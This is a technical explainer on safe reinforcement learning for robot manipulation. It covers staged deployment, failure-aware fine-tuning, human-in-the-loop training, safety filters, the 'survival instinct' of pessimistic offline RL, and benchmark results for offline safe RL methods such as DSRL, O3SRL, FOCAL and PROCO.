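A robot trained offline can drift into unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to behave unexpectedly, and checks before deployment can miss rare accidents. If its policy is frozen, it also keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose a robot with a frozen policy breaks 2 percent of the glasses it handles, while a robot that learns by trial and error breaks 30 in training and only 0.1 percent afterwards. After each has handled 1,000 glasses in deployment, the first robot has broken 20 and the second 31, including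 those broken in training. After 10,000, the totals are 200 and 40. Adding up breakages this way may be reasonable for glasses, but nobody would accept 30 injuries in training to prevent more later.

In practice, an engineer would withdraw the frozen policy long before it broke 200 glasses. The usual proposals are to deploy it in stages and to let a person override it. A robot might begin with plastic cups, at low speed and away from people, and move on only if it does well. Every stage still tests the policy on a physical robot, but the early mistakes do less damage.

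Wachi's group developed PLS, an algorithm for cautious deployment. PLS first trains a variant of the Decision Transformer offline. This network takes as input a target reward and a target *safety cost*, which is a running total of harm. The true cost often differs from the target, so after deployment PLS adjusts the two targets, using a statistical model of how they affect the results, and leaves the network unchanged. Tuning two numbers takes far fewer trials than retraining a network, and the group proves that PLS stays within the cost limit with high probability.

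The proof needs several assumptions, including a world with almost no randomness. The limit applies only to the average cost over attempts, so a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional serious accident.

A human override works best when failures develop slowly. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and a gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 12.5 centimetres in that time. An operator can stop an arm drifting towards a vase, but probably can't react in time to stop the gripper from squeezing it too hard.

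### Fine-tuning brings exploration back

Practice after offline training can correct mistakes that the policy would otherwise repeat. This *offline-to-online fine-tuning* starts from a trained policy, so the robot should make fewer wild movements than one that begins with random actions. But the robot improves only by trying new actions, so the original safety argument no longer applies.

Pessimism can even make the policy worse at first. Suppose a gentle grip succeeds 70 percent of the time, but a pessimistic critic values it at 0.3. If the robot tries a sideways grip that succeeds 40 percent of the time, the new data raise that grip's value to 0.4, and the policy switches to it until enough new data correct the gentle grip's value. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) warns of such miscalibrated values when a robot fits building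 parts together, because demonstrations may not include the sudden contact forces that occur when the robot acts alone. Its method draws half of each training batch from expert demonstrations and half from new experience, which keeps the policy closer to what the experts did.

Imitative policies have a similar problem if they train on their own attempts. In the sensor example, a policy that aims for the top 5 percent bumps the sensor in 0.2 percent of attempts. The table shows the results of repeatedly retraining it on its latest attempts, aiming for the top 5 percent each time.

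| Rounds of retraining | Only the robot's latest attempts | Half human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 21% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The bump stays rare for a round or two, which gives people some time to notice it and correct the reward. Keeping half of the human recordings slows the bump's spread but does not stop it.

### Predicting failures during fine-tuning

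Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, accept that fine-tuning involves exploration and try to make it less destructive. Their method, FARL, targets failures that need a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before the robot practises, FARL trains three networks offline:

- a *task policy*, from demonstrations of the task
- a *recovery policy*, from demonstrations of escaping when a failure is close
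- a *world model*, from both successful and failed attempts, which predicts the next states and whether they count as failures

During practice, the task policy proposes an action and the world model predicts the next few steps. FARL adds up the predicted failures, giving later ones less weight. If the total exceeds a threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. Only the task policy continues to learn, because there is too little failure data to keep updating the recovery policy safely.

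Li and colleagues first tested FARL on four simulated tasks, each with a million steps of fine-tuning. On average, FARL had 43.6 percent fewer failed attempts than Uni-O4, which uses the same kind of fine-tuning without protection. The table counts failed attempts for FARL and two altered versions. One predicts failures with an ordinary critic, and the other plans recovery actions inside the world model instead of using a recovery policy.

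| Simulated task | FARL | Ordinary critic | Planned escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both the world model and the recovery policy evidently help, but thousands of failures remain. The group's physical robot acts about five times a second, so a million steps would take about 56 hours. At the failure rates from simulation, it would fail 16 to 61 times an hour.

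The test on a physical arm used three similar tasks, with 50 practice attempts each. FARL reduced failures by 73.1 percent on average. This figure is based on failing steps, so one long failure may count several times. The table shows average returns before and after practice.

| Task on the physical arm | Uni-O4 | FARL |
|---|---|---|
| push a fragile object around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
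| push an object past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| kick a ball within bounds | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The paper reports that FARL raised performance by 11.3 percent on average. This figure matches FARL's improvement over its own starting scores during practice, not an advantage over Uni-O4, which started lower and improved by about 15 percent. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but the starting scores had standard deviations above 120, so the differences between the methods may be due to chance. The results support the claim that FARL fails less often without an obvious loss of performance, but not that it learns faster.

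To train the world model, an operator spent 10 to 20 minutes per task deliberately making the robot fail, and the 73.1 percent figure does not count these failures. They are probably less dangerous than accidental ones, because the operator can make the robot fail slowly and replace a fragile object with a cheap one. But they still happen on a real robot, and they cover only the failures the operator thought of. FARL's theory also assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones, which excludes cases where the fastest way to earn reward is dangerous.

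Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) describe the same dependence on data more generally in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*. When a robot uses a log to learn which states are safe to explore, the available demonstrations limit what it can learn later. Quessy and colleagues recommend balancing the variety of the data against the quality of the behaviour it records.

### Practising in a simulator

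A simulator also lets a policy learn without endangering anyone, and unlike a log, it shows what happens after a new action. A simulated arm can break a thousand glasses while learning not to squeeze too hard. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of simulators as a sign of how weak offline methods are, since engineers would often not need to build simulators if logs were enough.

A policy trained in simulation still has to move to a real robot, and its first run there is still a trial. The TriFinger's lifting expert, for example, learned entirely in simulation and succeeded much less often on hardware. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) concludes that simulation reduces how much practice a robot hand needs, but the policy must still adapt on the real hand. For a task with well-understood physics, training in a simulator may be safer than training offline on a narrow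 log. For soft objects and complicated contact, the simulator's errors become the main risk.

### Practising with a person ready to take over

A real robot can learn online without starting from unrestricted random movements. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which the robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises while a person watches. The person can take control at any time, and the algorithm learns from the corrections. The robot achieved near-perfect success on most tasks, including assembling a computer motherboard, after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. Its success rate was about double that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data.

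The system also needs a low-level controller that is safe enough for random actions. For tasks with contact, Luo and colleagues use one that pulls the arm towards a target position as a spring would, and they limit how far the target can be from the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, the spring pulls with at most 10 newtons, whatever the policy chooses. This limit protects the arm, but 10 newtons is enough to push a glass off a table.

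HIL-SERL does not always work so well. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), HIL-SERL succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts at the hardest assembly task after 140 minutes, while a newer method reached 62.5 percent after 122 minutes.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a physical robot arm to compare several approaches on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The offline policy is a large model fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task. Each success rate comes from 100 test runs.

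| Method | Success | Practice steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| offline imitation | 54% | – |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with FARL | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The offline policy failed in nearly half of its test runs, most often at insertion. It was trained by cloning rather than offline reinforcement learning, and on much less data than the other methods. Still, the result suggests that avoiding exploration can mean deploying a policy that fails far more often. FARL reduced the human workload by more than a quarter, and its four fewer successes in 100 runs could easily be due to chance.

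Less human control is not necessarily safer, and the table reports human effort rather than accidents. UniIntervene takes over when its estimate of progress stalls. It then finds a similar problem in an earlier attempt and steers the robot towards a high-value state that the attempt later reached. Deng and colleagues trained its value function offline, and if that function scores a hard squeeze as progress, UniIntervene may not step in.

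*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections and found that people don't intervene the way common simulated operators do. Tests with simulated operators may therefore mislead researchers about which method works best when a real person is watching.

### Filtering out dangerous actions

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it appears dangerous. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. If the function measures the distance to a wall, the filter might let the robot cover at most a tenth of that distance in one step. A robot 20 centimetres from the wall could then move 2 centimetres closer, while a robot 10 centimetres away could move only 1 centimetre.

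Filters can prevent most collisions, but they sometimes make robots less successful at their task. *SAGE* (2026) trained groups of robots to carry a load together. Adding a filter cut the number of steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but also lowered the success rate from 67.3 to 59.3 percent. With the filter still running, further changes to the training raised the success rate to 71.0 percent and reduced steps with collisions to 0.5 per thousand. The filter relies on predicted movements, so it does not guarantee that robots will avoid every collision.

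A policy may also come to depend on its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained with only a filter did much worse once the filter was removed. If the filter blocks every collision, the policy is unlikely to learn to avoid collisions itself. A policy that was also penalized during training for proposing dangerous actions could reach the goal without the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two filters on a simulated car. One uses a learned estimate of danger, which greatly reduced violations during training but has no formal guarantee. The other allows an action only if a simulated backup policy could then bring the car to a safe stop. That filter is provably safe in these tasks, where a stationary car stays safe. A walking robot can't use the same fallback because it falls over if it stops mid-stride.

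## Whether safe data produce safe behaviour

A safety filter works only if someone has first defined the danger. A pessimistic offline method might not need a definition if its log contains only safe behaviour, because it already avoids behaviour that is missing from the log. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they call offline learning "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe.

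### Training on the wrong rewards

Their argument starts from an experiment in which they replaced every reward in D4RL's logs of simulated walking robots with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Most rewards in the corruption tests described earlier were still correct, but here none carried the right information.

They then trained several offline methods on these logs, including ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic method. Its critic assigns the policy's actions the lowest values that still fit the log reasonably well. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores, all calculated with the true reward. The logs come from a later version of D4RL, so the cloning scores differ from those given earlier.

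| Log | Attempts in the log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

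On the medium hopper log, training with any of the three wrong rewards produced a better policy than training with the true reward. The logged attempts lasted 457 steps on average, while the policies trained on wrong rewards stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps allowed. This is strange because the true reward is given for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward favours falling over immediately. An online learner would probably discover that.

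### How pessimism keeps the hopper upright

Suppose the hopper receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, so the negated reward is −1 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying upright forever gives a discounted return of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100. Falling on the next step would end the attempt with a return of about −1, which is much better under the negated reward.

However, Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the log before training on wrong rewards. Falling then leads to states the log does not cover, and a pessimistic critic can give them the lowest value the software allows. In their version of ATAC, that value would be −200 here, so staying upright, at −100, is the better choice.

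Their theory generalises this example. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem, which is to maximise the return under the log's rewards, right or wrong, subject to

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] = 0

where c is 1 for any state and action that the log does not cover and 0 otherwise. The group proves this for ATAC and several other methods, including the model-based MOPO and MOReL. It uses the name *survival instinct* for the resulting tendency to stay within the data.

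Unlike cloning, the constraint covers all future steps. A cloned policy may copy a logged action that leads, ten steps later, to a point where the recordings stop, but a policy that satisfies the constraint has to avoid that action.

Staying within the data is enough only if the data allow little bad behaviour. The paper calls this property *positive data bias*. A log is 1/ε-positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem under any of the wrong rewards considered earns a true return within ε of the best possible. If a log contains gentle grips worth 1 and rim grips worth 0.5, a wrong reward can lead the policy to the rim grip, so ε is 0.5. If it contains only gentle grips, ε is 0 and the bias is infinite.

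The main theorem also needs a coverage condition. The coverage coefficient for the optimal policy must be finite, so the log has to include everything the best policy would do. The learned policy's return is then within ε of the best possible, plus a term that shrinks as the pessimism and the amount of data increase. A similar shrinking term limits

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × P(the policy has left the logged states by step t)

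which is the theorem's safety guarantee. Because of the discounting, late failures hardly count. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to leave the logged states at step 500 contributes only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. At the TriFinger's 50 commands a second, step 500 comes after ten seconds, so the limit would have to be extremely small to say much about a long shift.

### Where the right behaviour comes from

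If the rewards carry no useful information, the agent must learn from something else in the log. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, in which touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives −1. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched the lava. The other attempts ran to the time limit, and an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. PEVI, a pessimistic method that uses a table of values, learned the same route to the key whether the rewards were all zero, random or negated, while a policy trained to copy the logged actions failed.

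Suppose attempts last 20 steps and a pessimistic method values every step missing from a recording at −1. With zero rewards, an attempt that hits the lava at step 6 is worth −14, and one that reaches the key and stays there is worth 0. With negated rewards, the totals are −13 and −1, so reaching the key still scores higher. The method favours the good attempts because their recordings are longer, and the bad ones are shorter because a person or program had already recognised the lava and stopped recording.

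The group found a similar effect on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Successful attempts ended with a marker that the learner treats as lasting forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 92 percent of the time with negated rewards and 82 percent with true rewards, while cloning succeeded 58 percent of the time. The effect did not appear on every task. For example, ATAC opened a drawer 35 percent of the time with zero rewards, compared with 72 percent with true rewards and 88 percent for cloning. The researchers had added the success marker themselves. In the original benchmark every attempt lasts 500 steps, and they say its data generally have no such bias.

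HalfCheetah has no length bias, because it never falls and all its attempts last 1,000 steps. On the medium-expert log, wrong rewards produced scores of 41 to 46, about the level of the weaker half of the data. On the expert log, wrong rewards did almost no harm, because a policy can stay within that log only by running like the expert.

Broad coverage also weakens the effect. The medium-replay hopper log comes from many versions of a policy, so a new policy can behave in many ways and still stay within the data, and wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by between 24 and 53 points. The earlier experiments in which breadth helped more than quality used correct rewards. When the reward function may be wrong, a broad log gives the policy more opportunities to follow it into bad behaviour.

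A log can even bias a robot against what the user wants. Suppose a lab stops recording as soon as the arm grips the glass, but lets fumbled attempts run for 30 seconds. If the software treats the end of a successful recording as missing data instead of a real ending, pessimism will push the robot towards fumbling. Li and colleagues warn that with a bias like this, even the correct reward would not produce the intended behaviour.

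Changing the reward after the data are collected may not help either. If every operator reached over a colleague's hands to get the glass, a policy that has to stay within the log has no other route to take, even if an engineer adds a penalty for that one.

### Testing the claim of intrinsic safety

The safety claim follows from the theorem. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the logged data, then a sufficiently pessimistic policy will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The people or policies that collected the data need not have been safe, because an engineer can delete the unsafe states afterwards.

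That deletion is essential. If the data in the hopper example included a fall, falling would be worth about −1, compared with −100 for staying upright. A policy could then get the higher value by falling over while staying within the data.

However, deleting the falls can lower scores even when the rewards are correct. On the medium Walker2d log, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and only 2.1 with the true rewards but no falls. Its scores with wrong rewards, between 1.2 and 14.5, are therefore little evidence about the effect of the rewards. IQL dropped from 78.4 to 39.3 when the falls were deleted, below the 72.0 it scored with random rewards. The group suspects that value estimates become less stable without recorded endings. It did not prove its theorem for either method, and IQL has no explicit pessimism.

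Deleting the falls also explains some of the apparent benefit of wrong rewards. On the hopper's random log, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and between 18 and 31 with the wrong ones. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8.

These results, like most published ones, depended on hidden test runs. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of pessimism for each log and each wrong reward, and on the medium hopper log, the setting they chose for ATAC ranged from 1 to 100. Even with this tuning, the results could be unreliable. PSPI, another pessimistic method, averaged 101.1 over two tuning runs with random rewards on one hopper log, but 58.8 over ten new runs.

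The most direct test used 16 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. The log marks unsafe steps with a *cost*. Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The limit on the average total cost of an attempt was 34.29. ATAC exceeded it on 7 tasks and PSPI on 10. The best specialised safety method for each task, which was given the full log and the cost limit, exceeded that limit on 9 tasks.

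Deleting the unsafe steps therefore worked about as well as the specialised methods. But ATAC's lowest cost on any task was 0.51 of the limit, or about 17 per attempt, even though the log it trained on had zero cost. This result is hard to reconcile with the description "intrinsically safe". The theorem describes an idealised method and, as the group acknowledges, ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

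### A limit on the average cost

Specialised methods keep the unsafe steps in the log and learn from their costs. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return E[R] subject to

E[C] ≤ κ

where C is the total cost of an attempt and κ is the limit. A common approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The algorithm raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is cost to spare. Offline, it has to estimate whether the policy exceeds the limit, because the policy never runs during training.

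A limit on expected cost allows rare disasters. Suppose a delivery robot completes 99 of 100 runs at no cost, but in the other it pins someone against a wall for 500 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. The average cost is 0.01 × 500 = 5, which meets a limit of 10. Two such runs in 100 would raise the average to 10, which still meets the limit. A robot that lightly brushed the wall for 11 steps on every run, at the same cost per step, would average 11 and exceed it.

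As with the broken glasses earlier, test runs can easily miss the accident. In 20 runs, the measured cost has an 82 percent chance of being 0 and is otherwise at least 25, so it never equals the true value of 5.

The alternative is a constraint that must hold in every state the robot visits. The delivery robot violates it because one run in 100 contains an unsafe state, even if the other 99 are safe. Setting κ to 0 has the same effect in principle, because costs are never negative and so cannot cancel each other out.

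A constraint on every state also requires the method to account for future states. PROCO, from the previous section, does this by estimating whether any policy could still avoid a violation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a state *feasible* if such a policy exists. In feasible states, the policy should maximise reward without causing a violation, and in all others it should make the violation as small as possible. For example, if the delivery robot is already moving too fast to stop in time, it should brake hard, even if that means failing to make the delivery.

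### How often policies exceed their limits

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the standard benchmark for this problem. It contains more than 75,000 recorded attempts at 38 simulated tasks, made by policies trained under different cost limits. Each method trained policies for three cost limits per task, between 10 and 80 on the robot tasks.

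The table covers the 29 robot tasks and leaves out nine driving tasks. A method exceeds the limit on a task if its cost divided by the limit, averaged over the three limits, is above 1. Rewards are scaled so that 1 is the best return recorded for the task, then averaged separately over the 21 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and the eight from a similar suite, BulletSafetyGym.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Average reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Average reward, BulletSafetyGym |
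|---|---|---|---|
| cloning attempts that met the limit | 6 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| CDT | 15 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| CPQ | 18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| COptiDICE | 21 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| BCQ with a cost penalty | 22 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| cloning every attempt | 22 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| BEAR with a cost penalty | 24 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

CDT is a Decision Transformer that receives a target cost as well as a target return. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, and COptiDICE reweights the logged data to match a policy that meets the cost limit.

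Cloning only the attempts that met the limit was by far the safest approach, but its rewards were modest. This supports the idea that safe data produce safe behaviour, although the approach still failed on six tasks. Adding cost penalties to BCQ and BEAR did little better than cloning every attempt.

Liu and colleagues attribute the Q-learning methods' poor results to inaccurate cost estimates. A small error in a reward estimate often does no harm, because the policy only needs to rank actions correctly, but checking a cost limit requires the actual amount. If the true cost is 12 and the critic estimates 9, the policy appears to meet a limit of 10 and receives no penalty. If the true cost is 9 and the critic estimates 15, the policy becomes needlessly cautious. CPQ made both kinds of mistake. Its cost reached 12.5 times the limit on one button-pressing task, while on the driving tasks it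 had almost no cost and almost no reward.

### Stricter limits and newer methods

A later comparison suggests that DSRL's limits made cloning look safer than it is. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, October 2025) used the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 5. Cloning safe attempts had met DSRL's limits of 10, 20 and 40 on six of these tasks, but it met the limit of 5 on only one. CDT met the new limit on two tasks. Among newer methods, CCAC met it on four, and CAPS and FISOR each met it on six.

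The group's own method, O3SRL, met the limit on all eight. It changes the reward to

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

and trains an ordinary offline method, TD3+BC, on the result. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the allowed cost over the steps of an attempt. Every ten training steps, O3SRL chooses λ again from five fixed values. Over time it favours whichever λ gives the current policy the lowest modified return, so λ tends to be high when the policy costs too much and zero when it has cost to spare. This avoids running a separate off-policy evaluation every time λ changes, which the group considers too unstable.

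At least one policy failed even though its method's average cost was within the limit. On a simulated drone task, O3SRL's average cost was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. Since costs cannot be negative, those figures are possible only if two of the trained policies had almost no cost and the third had about twice the limit. An engineer who trained only one policy could therefore end up with an unsafe robot.

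In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues reported that their method, FOCAL, met the cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated, with returns that matched or exceeded those of other methods. FOCAL trains one pair of critics for reward and another for danger. It uses the lower of the two reward estimates and the higher of the two danger estimates, so it is pessimistic about both. The policy learns to increase reward in states that appear feasible and to reduce danger elsewhere. Once running, it considers a wide range of actions when far from danger and only typical ones when close.

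FOCAL accounts for safety in every state, but in the benchmark it is scored on whether its total cost stays within a limit, so it could meet every limit and still have entered unsafe states. Like all the results in this section, these come from simulators.

### Learning about danger without accidents

FOCAL learns from logs that contain both safe and unsafe attempts. PROCO is meant for logs without accidents, so it simulates accidents in a dynamics model and identifies them with a rule from a language model.

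The rule is designed to overstate the danger because the dynamics model becomes less accurate with every step it predicts. Suppose a wheeled robot needs 25 centimetres to stop and is 20 centimetres from a wall. If only contact with the wall counts as unsafe, the model has to predict the robot's movement correctly all the way to the wall. If the rule also marks anything closer than 15 centimetres as unsafe, the model only has to predict the next 5 centimetres.

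Xue and colleagues tested PROCO in May 2026 on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and all unsafe steps removed from the logs. The table shows how adding PROCO affected three existing methods.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, alone | Tasks within the limit, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
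| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Without PROCO, safe data rarely produced safe behaviour. Plain cloning met the cost limit on none of the 17 tasks, CDT on one and CCAC on three. The experiment did not include ATAC or PSPI, the methods in the survival-instinct test, but their average costs in that test would all have exceeded a limit of 10.

PROCO made all three methods much safer but cut their reward by at least half. On the HalfCheetah task, adding PROCO to CAPS gave a cost of 0 but reduced the reward from 0.98 to 0, so the resulting policy may be safe but not useful.

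PROCO also needs some examples of unsafe behaviour. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe steps per task to check the language model's rule. The rule had to recognise all 100 without marking too much of the safe log as dangerous, and if it failed, the language model tried again. Safety was poor when the researchers either skipped this check or did not ask for an overcautious rule. The choice of language model also made a difference.

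### Learning from accidents without copying them

Restoring accidents to the training data helps a method recognise danger, but it also gives the policy dangerous actions to copy. When Xue and colleagues restored between 10 and 100 percent of the unsafe data, PROCO became moderately less safe. They suspect that the cloning part of its training pulled the policy towards the unsafe actions. FISOR, by contrast, was far less safe than PROCO when the data contained few accidents. FISOR alone became a reasonable choice only with all the unsafe data, when it earned more reward than PROCO but was somewhat less safe.

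One way around this dilemma is to use accidents to estimate danger, but not as behaviour for the policy to copy. FOCAL does this in part. If its critics estimate that a logged action was unsafe and that a safe one was available, FOCAL still trains the critics on that entry, but not the policy. The robot navigation method from the previous section, which separates recorded collisions from successful journeys, uses the same idea.

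This depends on correct labels. Liu and colleagues falsely labelled up to 10 percent of the high-cost attempts as having a low cost and a high reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's rewards fell sharply and its costs rose. The equivalent in a navigation log would be a collision recorded as a fast, successful journey, which a learner would tend to imitate.

Correct labels are not always enough, either. In another test, the group removed the higher-reward half of the low-cost attempts, so most of the highest-reward behaviour left in the log was dangerous. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, the resulting policies usually had high rewards and high costs. When the group instead removed high-reward attempts from the high-cost half, costs tended to fall. A log that includes accidents therefore also needs examples of doing the job well without accidents.
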